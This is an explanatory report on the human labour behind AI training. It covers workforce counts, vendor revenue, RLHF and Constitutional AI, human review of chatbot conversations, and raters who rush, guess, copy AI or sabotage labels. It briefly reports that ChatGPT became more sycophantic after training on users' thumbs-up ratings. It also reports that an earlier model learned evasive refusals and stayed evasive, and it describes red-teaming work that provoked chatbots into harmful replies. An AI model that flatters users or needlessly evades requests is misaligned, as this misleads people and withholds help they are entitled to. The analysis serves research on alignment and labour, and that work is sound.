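The World Bank also cites an older estimate of 48 million online gig workers in 2013, less than a third of the figure from a decade later. Part of the difference is due to the researchers searching harder the second time for regional platforms and for people who don't speak English. The 2013 estimate also shows that a registered account can involve very little paid work, since the whole market had revenue of $2 billion that year, or about $42 per worker.

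Demand for online gig work rose by 41 per cent between 2016 and early 2023, according to The Star's *Online gig work is growing rapidly, but workers lack job protections* (2023). That is about 5 per cent a year, and nearly all of the growth came before ChatGPT was released.

Estimates for data work alone are vaguer. *Invisible Workers Visible Harms* (2026), from Germany's development agency GIZ, refers to "millions of human workers", mostly in poorer countries. The ITU, a United Nations agency, is similarly general about the workforce in its summary of an ILO session. Rani, Gobel and Dhir (2024), in *Development of AI*, report that AI has increased the number of outsourcing companies, but more companies could be sharing the same amount of work.

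Adding up companies' staff doesn't give a reliable count of these workers. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* found staff figures for ten firms, including 410,000 employees for Teleperformance Nigeria and 82,000 for Majorel Kenya. These are probably the worldwide totals of the parent groups, most of whose staff answer customers' calls. The figure for another firm, Africashore, is 3,047,956, which is almost certainly an error because it would make the firm one of the largest employers in the world.

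### Five sizes for one workforce

The size of Mercor's workforce depends on who is counted. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, by its chief executive, Foody (2026), counts more than five million experts in its network. Sacra, which researches private companies, gives a pool of 300,000, about a third of whom Mercor had hired at least once. *The horizon of expertise*, published in October 2025 by Felicis, a Mercor investor, reported 30,000 experts who together received more than $1.5 million a day and earned $85 an hour on average.

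At $85 an hour, $1.5 million a day pays for about 17,600 hours of work a day, or about 123,500 a week. That is the work of about 3,100 people in 40-hour jobs.

| What counts as a Mercor worker | Number |
|---|---|
| Someone in its network, November 2026 | more than 5 million |
| Someone in its pool, according to Sacra | more than 300,000 |
| Someone it has ever hired, according to Sacra | more than 100,000 |
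| Someone active in a typical week | about 30,000 |
| A full-time equivalent (40 paid hours a week), October 2025 | about 3,100 |

The weekly headcount is about ten times the number of full-time equivalents, and the network is more than 160 times the weekly headcount. The last row depends on an average pay figure from an investor with an interest in making Mercor look generous. At $40 an hour, the same money would pay for about 6,600 full-time equivalents.

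Sama, the Nairobi outsourcing firm, and Mercor account for roughly equal hours of work, although Mercor has about ten times as many workers. Sama employs between 2,000 and 4,000 people in East Africa, according to Brailsford's student report, *Outsourced, traumatised and uncredited*. Its staff in the Nairobi trial worked about 22 nine-hour shifts a month. At that rate, 2,000 to 4,000 people would work between 91,000 and 183,000 hours a week, a range that includes the estimate for Mercor. Comparing headcounts would therefore overstate how common Mercor's expert work is relative to Sama's low-paid work.

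Scale AI, another vendor, claims to have more than 700,000 workers with degrees, 科技迷M reports. In March 2026 the delivery company DoorDash opened AI training tasks to its eight million couriers, according to the newsletter Breaking Even. If one courier in a hundred did an hour of this work a week, DoorDash would have 80,000 active data workers, far more than Mercor, but their hours would add up to only 2,000 full-time jobs.

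### OpenAI's contractors

Developers seldom reveal how many people train their models, but according to an internal document obtained by the news site 404 Media, OpenAI projects can include more than ten thousand contractors. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), which reports the figure, draws on internal documents and interviews with three people working on the projects.

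OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to train InstructGPT, compared with the ten thousand people counted on its projects in 2026, so this kind of work has not disappeared as models have improved. But InstructGPT was a single research project, and OpenAI's 2026 projects cover far more products and users. The later count may also include people who work a few hours a week or who have stopped working on a project, and it does not measure what they earn.

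Adding these contractors to Mercor's 30,000 would count some people twice. Two of the people Cox interviewed worked on OpenAI projects through Mercor. Someone who also had accounts with Outlier and Prolific could be counted four times.

### More money for human data

Spending shows much clearer growth. *Feeding the machine*, an article on the data industry, says there are no good statistics but cites rough estimates from investors and industry insiders that AI labs spent over $10 billion on data in 2025. About five companies accounted for most of it. *A Stargate for Data*, by willdepue, puts spending on vendors at roughly $7 billion a year, excluding the labs' own data work. The estimates may be compatible, since the higher one could include some of that internal work.

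Vendors' revenue also suggests growth. Scale AI earned about $870 million in 2024 and expected $2 billion in 2025, according to ddkang's *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*. Its rival Surge AI earned about $1.2 billion in 2024, according to Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026).

Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese account of a report by The Information. Its revenue reached an annual rate of $2 billion in June, a figure also reported by Riley (2026) in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation to take AI agent evaluation*.

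Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors. It now says on its website that it pays them $4 million a day, up from an earlier figure of $2 million. The new figure is plausible, because two thirds of $2 billion in annual revenue is about $3.7 million a day.

Mercor still had "more than 30,000" people active each week in May 2026, according to *When you go from $2 million a month*, by its engineers Brazeal and Shimozawa (2026). If that number hasn't changed and average pay is still $85 an hour, the typical contractor now works about eleven hours a week, up from about four. More likely, the headcount is out of date and Mercor has more people working. Either way, its contractors almost certainly work far more hours in total than they did in 2025, unless average pay has more than doubled. But by most standards, $85 an hour is not low pay.

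Revenue may become a less reliable guide to labour. 茄子 reports that Mercor kept 33 per cent of its revenue as gross profit in the second quarter of 2026 and expects to keep 46 per cent next year. If payments to contractors make up the rest, revenue could grow by 24 per cent without any increase in total payments to contractors.

Developers also spend part of their data budgets on software. Epoch AI notes that in 2025 Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on training environments, which are simulated workplaces or programs where a model practises tasks. People must build these environments, but some researchers think they could replace part of the feedback that people now give.

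### How spending can rise while low-paid hours fall

Suppose a developer buys two kinds of work. General annotators earn $5 an hour and work full time, or 2,000 hours a year. Experts earn $100 an hour and work about five hours a week, or 250 hours a year. As its models improve, the developer buys half as much general work and five times as much expert work.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| General hours | 8 million | 4 million |
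| Expert hours | 0.2 million | 1 million |
| Total hours | 8.2 million | 5 million |
| Total pay | $60 million | $120 million |
| Average hourly pay | $7.32 | $24 |
| General annotators | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Experts | 800 | 4,000 |
| Total people | 4,800 | 6,000 |

Spending doubles and the workforce grows by a quarter, but total hours fall by 39 per cent and half of the low-paid jobs disappear. General annotators now receive only a sixth of that spending, so the developer would have to spend $240 million, four times the original budget, to keep all 4,000 of them.

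There are signs of such a shift. The newsletter Breaking Even reported in April 2026 that expert work was booming while general work was moving to cheaper countries or being automated. Breaking Even can earn commission when readers apply for some of the jobs it lists, and it tracks public information rather than hours worked. Still, the end of Mechanical Turk and the cuts to moderation teams fit its account.

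Expert work need not be expensive, however. For *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a test of AI agents that operate computers, a vendor recruited annotators who mostly had degrees in engineering, science or business. Of these annotators, 56 per cent lived in India, 24 per cent in Nigeria, and the rest in Brazil, Pakistan and Ethiopia. The group was probably small, since every country's share is a multiple of 4 per cent. But this example shows that developers can replace an annotator who has no degree with an engineer and still hire in countries where wages are low.

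Subcontracting can also turn a generous budget into poor pay. Huxiu describes a Chinese order worth 5 million yuan (about $740,000) that passed through several companies, until the price was only 1.5 to 3 yuan (22 to 44 US cents) an item. The first 5 per cent of the data was carefully labelled and the rest was padding. An analyst who saw only the original contract could not tell how little the last subcontractor received.

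### Cheaper automation or more investment?

*Where does AI come from?* (2025) points out that AI companies buy human data as an input, so the amount of work depends heavily on their plans. These companies have been expanding very quickly. OpenAI's research and development spending rose from $7.81 billion in 2024 to $19.18 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot. Axios' *AI's $1 trillion risk keeps growing* (2026) reports that the biggest technology firms were on track to spend $700 billion on AI in 2026, twice as much as in 2025.

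A simple identity helps to separate the two causes:

hours of data work = AI investment × share spent on data workers ÷ cost per hour

If investment doubles and the other two terms stay the same, hours double even if automation has no effect. Automation itself adds work only if each dollar of investment pays for more human hours than before.

The available figures show little sign of this. OpenAI's research spending grew about 2.5-fold in 2025, and Scale AI expected its revenue to grow about 2.3-fold. One developer and one vendor's forecast are weak evidence about the industry, but spending on data seems to have grown roughly in line with investment. If hiring experts has raised the average cost of an hour of work, the number of hours has grown more slowly than spending.

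Cheaper labelling is also an unlikely cause because labelling is a small part of the cost of AI. The $10 billion that labs spent on data in 2025 was about 3 per cent of what the biggest technology firms spent on AI. If that proportion is right, free data would make AI about 3 per cent cheaper. Even if sales rose 2 per cent for every 1 per cent fall in price, they would rise by only about 6 per cent. The effect could be larger for particular models, since ddkang argues that human data probably costs more than computing in the last stage of training.

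Automation may still have increased data work indirectly. As models became able to do more jobs, investors put more money into AI, and developers spent some of it paying people to train models for still more jobs. Gray and Suri could reasonably call this a last-mile effect. But it depends on investors staying confident, and Axios warns that the spending may never pay off. If investment fell, many of these jobs could disappear even if the models didn't improve.

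Investment in AI can't explain why so many people are available for this work. The job site Handshake found in August 2025 that vacancies on the site were down 16 per cent from a year earlier and that each attracted 26 per cent more applications, according to 科技迷M. In such a market, vendors can find workers easily even if they offer lower pay.

### Which view the numbers favour

The evidence gives the most support to the view that data work is becoming more skilled, but only as a description of where developers spend their money. The growth is easiest to see at companies that sell expert work, and the figures do not show that people who used to draw boxes around cars in images now earn more.

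The published figures count against the strongest version of the takeover view, that better models will soon require hardly any human work. The weaker version, that models are taking over simple and badly paid tasks, may well be right. The last-mile argument is right that companies keep finding new uses for people, but no count shows that low-paid hours are rising. Those hours could be growing in India and Nigeria faster than they are disappearing elsewhere without the published figures showing it. Headcounts can't test the bargaining-power view, because it is a claim about who sets pay.

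The missing data are the yearly hours by task described earlier, with country and hourly wage added. Researchers could then count the hours that pay less than, say, one and a half times the local minimum wage, and see whether the total rises. They would also need to match workers across vendors so that they count a person with four accounts only once.

Mercor could supply part of this, because its monitoring software records contractors' time to the second. But the software doesn't record the hours that people like Chris work with it switched off.

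## Whether aligning AI models depends on insecure workers

Much data work makes models more capable. For example, chemists write questions that a model can't yet answer. Alignment work shapes how a model behaves, including when it refuses a request and whether it flatters people. If alignment depends on badly treated workers, that is a problem for AI safety as well as for the workers.

A need for human judgement doesn't by itself make alignment depend on insecure workers. A developer's own staff or a few dozen raters could supply that judgement. Even if alignment takes thousands of raters, it doesn't follow that their jobs have to be insecure.

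### What people do at each stage

Training usually starts with example answers. According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on the model of that name, workers at outside vendors wrote 27,540 such answers. Meta then stopped collecting them because a check of 180 examples showed that the model's own answers were often as good as the handwritten ones, and it decided to put more of its annotators' effort into comparing answers. Automating one task therefore led to more human work on another, much as the last-mile argument predicts.

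Some example answers now come from specialists. The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that at least 300 people earned $100 an hour answering advanced scientific questions. Each question took about two hours, so each answer paid about $200. OpenAI used the answers to help its models with similar questions from customers, a purpose that has more to do with the models' knowledge than with their behaviour.

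Comparing answers takes many more judgements. Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons for Llama 2. For each one, an annotator wrote a request, picked the better of two answers and marked how much better it was. If each comparison took five minutes, all of them would take about 118,000 hours, or a year's full-time work for 59 people.

Meta couldn't collect all of the annotators' comparisons at the start, because a reward model becomes less accurate when the model it scores begins to answer differently. Annotators therefore supplied new comparisons every week. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training for Meta's next model, Llama 3, each with new human ratings. Annotators also edited the better answer to improve it.

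Raters also label answers as safe or unsafe. In 35 per cent of Llama 2's safety comparisons, both answers were unsafe, so the raters had to read a lot of harmful text.

The best-known safety labels came from Kenya, where Sama's workers in Nairobi read and labelled passages for an OpenAI filter meant to recognise descriptions of violence and sexual abuse. They earned less than $2 an hour, according to a 2023 TIME magazine report cited in AI Productivity. TIME found that OpenAI had agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour, while the labellers took home between $1.32 and $2. Sama said the price also covered its other costs, including supervisors and quality checks. Unlike most crowdworkers, these labellers were employees, so an employment contract does not rule out low pay and distressing material.

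Red teaming means trying to make a model misbehave so that developers can fix it. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic asked crowdworkers to provoke its chatbot into saying offensive and harmful things, and to pick the more harmful of two replies. Anthropic told them in the instructions that the project was confidential and not to share any details.

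People also judge whether the training worked. Ouyang and colleagues found that OpenAI's contractors preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a version of GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. Most of these contractors had also supplied the training data, but a separate group who had supplied none preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often.

### Small teams and what they earned

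Some of these early projects used few people. Ouyang and colleagues chose about 40 contractors by testing how well candidates recognised sensitive text, ranked answers and replied to difficult requests. In an anonymous survey that 19 of the contractors answered, the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi.

Anthropic relied on about 30 regular workers, half from Upwork and half from Mechanical Turk, and gave much of the red teaming to a wider group. At one point, about 20 people had produced 80 per cent of the data. The final dataset had about 162,000 comparisons, so at that share the 20 would have made an average of about 6,500 each.

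*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), also from Anthropic, gives exact rates. So does *Safe RLHF* (2023), a research project that trained separate models to score helpfulness and harm.

| Project | Workers | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | about 40 | those surveyed generally thought it fair |
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | about 30 regulars and a wider group | meant to be well above California's minimum wage |
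| Anthropic's red teaming | 324 in the United States | $7.50–$9.50 for five conversations, or $20 an hour |
| Safe RLHF | crowdworkers at a data company | $7.02–$9.09 an hour |
| OpenAI's filter, through Sama | a few dozen | $1.32–$2 an hour |

Anthropic estimated that red teamers could finish at least ten conversations an hour, which comes to $15 to $19 in hourly pay. California's minimum wage was then $15, so a slower worker could have earned less than that. The *Safe RLHF* rates were much lower in dollars but about two to two and a half times the local average.

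### Replacing human ratings with a model's

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, set out a way for Anthropic to train a model to avoid harm without human ratings of harmful answers. The "constitution" is a list of about ten written principles. The method works like this:

1. Engineers take a model that people have already trained to be helpful and give it a request meant to provoke a harmful answer, such as how to hack into a neighbour's wifi.
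2. They ask the model to criticise its own answer according to one of the principles, and then to rewrite it. They can repeat this several times with different principles.
3. They train a new model on the final rewrites.
4. The new model writes two answers to each harmful request, and a model acting as judge picks the one that better follows a principle.
5. Engineers train a reward model on these AI choices about harm, mixed with human choices about helpfulness. The rest of the process is the same as in RLHF.

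Anthropic made the change partly because crowdworkers had rewarded an earlier model for evasive replies to harmful requests, and the model sometimes stayed evasive for the rest of the conversation. Anthropic wanted it to explain its objections instead. A constitution is also quicker to revise than thousands of ratings.

People still did much of the work. Crowdworkers had written many of the harmful requests, raters made all the judgments about helpfulness, and other crowdworkers compared the finished models. The researchers chose the principles in a way they admit was fairly ad hoc, and wrote 438 comparisons to test whether models could recognise the better answer.

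About 44,000 of the 162,000 comparisons in Anthropic's earlier collection concerned harm. Replacing only those with AI feedback would have removed about 27 per cent of the human ratings. This could help workers more than removing the same number of other ratings, because the harm comparisons required people to read the worst answers.

### Training without any human ratings

Anthropic researchers and others later tried to remove the remaining human labeling. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) had a model label its own training data, on the theory that it had already learned from human-written text what "helpful" and "harmless" mean.

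Their method looks for a set of labels that fit together. It gives each possible set a score:

score = α × predictability − contradictions

Predictability is high when the model can guess each label from all the others. One example of a contradiction is a pair of labels that rank answer A above answer B and B above A. The number α sets how much predictability counts. The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight, and adds or changes one at a time. It keeps every change that raises the score. It also occasionally keeps one that lowers the score, which helps it recover from a bad start.

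Wen and colleagues used this method to label 5,000 pairs of answers and trained a reward model on those labels. They used the reward model to train a version of Claude 4 Sonnet and compared it with a version trained on the human labels that Anthropic uses for its products. The two versions scored about the same on average, though the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and programming.

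The safety result is striking because one might expect human ratings to matter most for safety. However, another of Anthropic's reward models scored both versions, and it may have shared some of the model's blind spots. People who use a chatbot for months could notice faults that this test missed.

Wen and colleagues also designed a task that their method could not do. They imagined someone who likes poems about the sun, and made pairs of poems in which only one mentioned it. The model was not told about this preference and did no better than guessing. A developer that wants something unusual from its model has to convey that through a written rule, examples or ratings. Wen and colleagues expect people to keep writing the principles and checking that models interpret them as intended.

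### Who checks the AI judge?

On at least some tests, models now agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. In *TaP* (2025), people and models compared 300 pairs of answers. The people agreed with each other almost 80 per cent of the time, and models agreed with them at around that rate, in one case 90 per cent. The models agreed with each other more than 90 per cent of the time, which could mean that they were more consistent than people or that they made the same mistakes.

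AI judges often also depend on earlier human work. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the models that rated answers received almost the same written guidelines as the human annotators, along with up to eight examples from a trusted set, so the people who wrote the guidelines influenced even ratings they never saw.

Measuring a judge's overall accuracy takes few people, as with the earlier spot checks of labels. If the judge agrees with human raters 80 per cent of the time, about 1,540 human comparisons are enough to measure that rate to within two percentage points. But a developer that wants the same precision for each of 20 topics in each of 50 languages needs about 1.54 million comparisons, slightly more than Meta collected for Llama 2.

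An average can also hide poor performance on difficult cases. One of Llama 2's reward models matched annotators' choices in 94 per cent of safety comparisons where they had rated one answer significantly better, but in only 55 per cent where they saw almost no difference, which is barely better than chance. More human ratings may not help much with these cases, because people find them hard too.

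### Project Lily

Cox (2026) reported in September, in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, that OpenAI was still hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and to rate and criticise the replies. Internal documents showed the contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic (less inclined to tell users what they want to hear) and not to describe itself as if it were human.

Users' feedback had made the flattery worse. In 2025 OpenAI began to train ChatGPT partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, the company later acknowledged that this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users rate enormous numbers of replies for free, but they are unlikely to mark down a compliment they enjoyed. A paid reviewer told to look for flattery is probably a better judge.

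A written principle against flattery could do part of this job. Someone would still have to read conversations to check whether the model followed it, and an AI judge trained on choices made by people who had been flattered might miss the problem.

The reviewers are largely hidden from users. One person who works with the conversations told Cox that users probably don't imagine a contractor reading them. According to Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, reviewers don't see usernames, but they can see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about a user, which sometimes suggests where that person lives. OpenAI uses software to remove personal details but admits that the software can miss some.

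OpenAI didn't answer when Cox's publication, 404 Media, asked where the company tells users about human reviewers, but it pointed to a help page after the report came out. OpenAI now explains in its guide to consumer data that its staff and service providers may read chats to improve its models unless the user has opted out.

Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review. Constantin reports that it does so only for users who have switched the setting on, and that it removes account identifiers first. Anthropic's researchers developed Constitutional AI and helped develop the method that uses no human labels, so the company would be well placed to do without reviewers if these methods were enough. That it still uses reviewers suggests they add something.

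Nieman Lab interviewed Partika, a worker who reviews chatbot conversations for the vendor Outlier. The conversations are real but anonymised, and come from products like Meta AI or ChatGPT. She uses a rubric to check, for instance, whether a cover letter mentions the right experience. Most of her projects pay $17 to $20 an hour, and she values being able to work whenever she has time.

### What developers disclose

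The research papers from 2022 and 2023 contain more information about raters than OpenAI's current public explanations. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists "human trainers" among its sources of data and notes that the company increasingly uses synthetic data, which models produce. It does not mention the trainers' pay or contracts. The guide to consumer data describes reviewers' privacy training and duty of confidentiality but not their pay. Both pages are for users, so they are only weak evidence of what OpenAI tells its suppliers.

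Anthropic's minimum pay of $16 an hour is more specific than OpenAI's statement that it has strict rules on fair pay, but the minimum doesn't guarantee workers hours or notice.

*Safe RLHF* is unusually informative because it covers working hours as well as pay. Its crowdworkers had eight-hour weekdays, free weekends and regular in-person meetings to reduce stress. However, the pay figures are what the data company agreed to pay in its contract, not what workers said they received.

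Workers' own accounts are often less reassuring. In October 2025, a worker writing in The Spinoff described colleagues who believed their jobs were safe until the day they lost them. The writer's pay fell in steps to $25 an hour for a set number of minutes on each task and about $14 an hour for any extra time. Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* quotes an investigation of the people who rate Google's Gemini through GlobalLogic. One rater had 30 minutes for each task when she started and 15 minutes some months later.

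### Human judgement, many raters, insecure jobs

Even with better models, alignment needs some human judgement, because someone has to decide how a model should behave. Bai and colleagues point out that developers can't avoid choosing principles, even if they never write them down. But paid raters don't have to make these choices. A few researchers chose the principles for the first constitution, and they thought a larger group should help write later ones.

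It is less certain that alignment needs many paid raters. OpenAI and Anthropic trained early chatbots with a few dozen regular workers, and Wen and colleagues matched human labels on average without using any raters. But companies that could save money by dismissing raters still hire hundreds of them, most likely because raters remain useful for finding new faults, covering more languages and checking AI judges. If so, the number a developer needs depends on how thorough it wants to be.

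A better test would compare two versions of one model, one trained with many human ratings and the other with very few. People who didn't know which version they were using would judge both over several months. If they noticed no difference in safety, the case for large teams of raters would be much weaker.

There is little evidence that any stage of alignment requires insecure work. *Safe RLHF* used people with regular hours. Anthropic's researchers kept in daily contact with their regular workers and raised their pay rate when a slower model made tasks take longer. Anthropic also found it easier to get very high-quality conversations on platforms where it could pay by the hour. Workers on Mechanical Turk, who were paid by the task, produced data much faster, so task-based pay is attractive to a developer in a hurry.

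Companies have reason to want a flexible workforce, since a developer may need a tax lawyer or a Swahili speaker for only a week and has to be able to drop people who give careless ratings. A vendor can still pay for waiting time, give notice and let people appeal against dismissal. Sama's entry-level staff in the Nairobi trial stayed for an average of 25 months, which suggests that a vendor can offer steady jobs even though clients' projects end.

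Better terms for workers would raise costs, but probably not enough to stop anyone from aligning a model. If a rater spends one hour in every five waiting unpaid for tasks, paying for that hour would raise the cost of the work by 25 per cent. At five minutes per comparison, doubling pay from $15 to $30 an hour would have added about $1.8 million to the cost of Llama 2's ratings. Across the industry, doubling every data worker's pay would raise the cost of AI by about 3 per cent at most.

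## What happens when raters use AI, guess or rush

A rater who picks answer A without reading either answer sends the developer the same click as one who chose A after spending five minutes checking the facts. The developer seldom has a known right answer to compare the click with, so it may not notice the careless rating for weeks, if at all.

### Why guessing can pay

Suppose a vendor pays $1 per comparison. A rater who spends five minutes on each comparison earns $12 an hour, while one who guesses in a minute earns $60. Suppose also that careful raters choose the same answer as an unhurried expert 80 per cent of the time, and guessers do so half the time.

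The vendor could have an expert recheck one comparison in ten and fine the rater for a wrong answer. Guessing would raise the share of comparisons fined from 2 per cent to 5 per cent, but it would save four minutes per comparison, worth 80 cents at a careful rater's hourly pay. The fine would have to be about $27 to cancel that gain, and careful raters would then lose 53 cents of every dollar they earned to fines for honest mistakes.

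Threatening to remove raters from the project works better, because the vendor can check many answers before it decides. Over 100 rechecked comparisons, a careful rater gets about 80 right and a guesser about 50. But the threat is weak when raters have little to lose, as on a project that may end next week. It also works badly if careful raters think they could be dismissed anyway. *Uber & Google AI training contractors tell of long hours* (Bitter, 2026) describes contractors who complained of opaque dismissals, although four who worked for Uber said it paid more per hour than similar jobs they had held.

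According to the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, American platforms generally pay when workers submit a task, while Chinese ones often pay only after the work has passed a check. Paying after a check discourages guessing, but it leaves workers unpaid if the check wrongly rejects their work.

Hourly pay removes the direct reward for speed, but vendors often set a time limit instead. GlobalLogic's raters started at $16 an hour, or $21 for more specialised "super raters", according to the investigation that Casilli reposted. One GlobalLogic rater's limit fell from 30 minutes a task to 15.

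### Contractors removed for using AI

In September 2026 Cox reported that vendors had dismissed several contractors on OpenAI projects for using AI to do their work. One contractor said people used AI "all the time" and that it was the surest way to lose the job. Another, who had felt no joy in the job and wanted "a little boost", admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of the work.

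Mercor, which employed two of the people Cox interviewed, replied that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects. It said it invests heavily in detecting misuse and immediately removes workers once it confirms they have broken the rule.

A fourth contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies, said they either chose answers at random without paying attention or deliberately picked the worst one to sabotage the training. They doubted that this made much difference, since hundreds of others were rating too.

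A forum thread started by Infrapink quotes an unnamed article about two more workers, under the pseudonyms "Alice" and "Bob". Alice felt no guilt about using ChatGPT and said only the sloppiest users get caught. Bob used AI at Outlier against the rules, and Outlier then promoted him to a job that included catching others who did the same. He looked for signs of AI in screenshots that monitoring software took of workers' desktops at random intervals.

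These accounts show that raters sometimes cheat in each of these ways, but they can't show how many do. People who cheat also have an obvious reason to believe that everyone else does too.

### How common is it?

The best-known estimate of AI use by crowd workers dates from June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT appeared. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 each to summarise the abstracts of medical papers. They trained software to distinguish ChatGPT's summaries from those people wrote before it existed, then ran it on 46 new summaries by 44 workers. The software classed 21 of them (46 per cent) as AI-written, or 15 (33 per cent) counting only those it rated at least 98 per cent likely to be. With so few summaries, the true share could plausibly have been from 20 to 61 per cent.

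In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) repeated the task a month later with 168 people on Prolific and estimated that about a third used AI. They then randomly assigned 720 people to nine versions of the task. When nothing discouraged AI use, an estimated 27.6 per cent used it. The estimate fell to 15.9 per cent when the researchers directly asked people not to use AI and showed the abstract as an image, so that nobody could copy and paste the text. A milder request to use "your own words" made little difference.

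Of 31 workers whose summaries showed clear signs of AI, such as text pasted from ChatGPT's web page, only 11 admitted using it.

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026 for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had seen AI use in their data. That is a share of researchers, not of workers, and a researcher who found one suspicious answer among thousands would count. The figure was 60 per cent among those with more than five years' experience, who had had more chances to come across AI use. Researchers who worry about the problem were probably more likely to reply, while others may have missed cases in their own data. Nine respondents said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey.

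All these figures cover written text, not preference ratings. Pasting a 100-word summary from ChatGPT saves a lot of effort. Clicking on A or B takes only a second, but a rater who wants to choose well must first read both answers, and many projects also require a written explanation. Raters may therefore use AI less or more often than people who write summaries.

The 2023 studies also suggest that low pay isn't the whole explanation. Workers earned about $15 an hour on Mechanical Turk and £9 to £10 on Prolific, and a large minority still seem to have used AI.

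### What guessing does to the ratings

Suppose raters are right 80 per cent of the time and then start to flip a coin for 30 per cent of their ratings. The other 70 per cent are as good as before, so overall accuracy is

0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 50% = 71%

Developers can ask several people to rate the same comparison and take the majority's choice. With three careful raters, the majority is right about 90 per cent of the time, and the coin flips reduce this to 80 per cent. The table also includes a case where every rater copies the same AI model, which is right 85 per cent of the time.

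| Raters per comparison | All careful | 30% coin flips | All copy one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 71% | 85% |
| 3 | 90% | 80% | 85% |
| 5 | 94% | 85% | 85% |
| 7 | 97% | 89% | 85% |

Random guesses are as likely to favour A as B, so they tend to cancel out. Seven raters who sometimes guess are almost as accurate as three careful ones, but the developer pays more than twice as much for them.

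Even with one rater per comparison, a reward model can average out some of the guessing because it learns from thousands of comparisons. In the formula given earlier, a two-point lead means raters choose the better answer 88 per cent of the time. If 30 per cent of ratings are coin flips, they choose it only 77 per cent of the time, and the reward model learns a lead of about 1.2 points. It still ranks the two answers correctly, but it pushes the main model less strongly towards the better one.

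*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) found a similar pattern in small models with up to two billion parameters. The reward signal halved only after Wu corrupted between a sixth and a third of the labels. Accuracy on the usual test, which measures only whether a reward model ranks pairs correctly, barely changed. So training tolerates a fair amount of bad data, but a developer who relies on that test may not notice how much there is.

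Sabotage does more damage per person than guessing. Someone who can spot the better answer 80 per cent of the time but deliberately picks the other one is right only 20 per cent of the time. If one rater in ten does this, overall accuracy falls from 80 to 74 per cent, compared with 77 per cent if that person flips a coin. The saboteur who doubted having any effect could be right if hundreds of people rated every comparison, but when each comparison has a single rater, nobody can outvote them. A consistent saboteur is easier to find than a guesser, though, because their answers disagree with other people's far more often than random answers would.

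### When raters share a model's mistakes

Adding raters does not improve the results in the last column of the table, because people who copy the same model all make the same mistakes. Copying can raise the accuracy of a single rating, from 80 to 85 per cent in this example, while making a group of raters less accurate.

If only some raters copy the model, the result depends on how many do. Suppose careful raters are right on 80 per cent of the comparisons that the model gets wrong. If 30 per cent of raters copy the model and the rest are careful, 56 per cent of the ratings on those comparisons are right, and a large enough majority vote corrects the mistake. If 40 per cent copy, only 48 per cent are right, and adding raters makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

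People probably struggle with many of the same comparisons that models do. If careful raters are right only 60 per cent of the time on these, the majority vote starts to fail once a sixth of all raters copy a model's wrong answer.

Some evidence suggests that AI makes workers' answers more alike. In the Prolific study, the summaries that Veselovsky and colleagues classed as AI-written had a similarity score of 46 per cent, against 27 per cent for the human ones. But the AI-written summaries also kept more of the abstracts' key terms, 40 per cent against 31 per cent, so they might have satisfied a customer who only wanted good summaries.

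Some developers appear to allow AI help. The guidelines for human annotators in *Skywork-Reward-V2* mention using language models and web search, which makes sense for checking facts but is riskier for judging which answer a person would like. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested how AI suggestions affect subjective labelling, using 200 quotations from each of two collections. Five people labelled each quotation with no help. Others saw a model's suggested labels as text, with or without a note that they came from AI, or as a coloured highlight. People tended to accept the suggestions, which shifted their labels towards the model's and made the model look more accurate when the researchers tested it against those labels.

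Ratings copied from AI may not ruin a model, since the version of Claude that Wen and colleagues trained without human labels scored about as well on average as the one trained with them. The greater danger arises when developers compare an AI judge with human raters to find the judge's blind spots. If the raters secretly used a similar model, they will agree with the judge and its blind spots will stay hidden.

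### Would better pay or more time help?

Raising everyone's base pay seems to have little effect on how carefully they work, at least in short experiments. In *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"*, Mason and Watts (2009) varied Mechanical Turk workers' pay for putting traffic photographs in order and solving word puzzles. Better-paid workers did more tasks but did not do them better. They also thought their work was worth more, so they felt no better rewarded than the others. The way people were paid mattered more. Those who earned money only for completing a larger unit of work did better, for less pay, than those on an equivalent piece rate.

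Bonuses for good work have a better record. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Slivkins and colleagues, 2015) found that bonuses improved proofreading on Mechanical Turk if they were large enough to notice, but made no difference on some other tasks. It concluded that bonuses help when extra effort produces better work. Extra effort probably helps raters compare two long legal answers, but it may not help them choose between two short poems.

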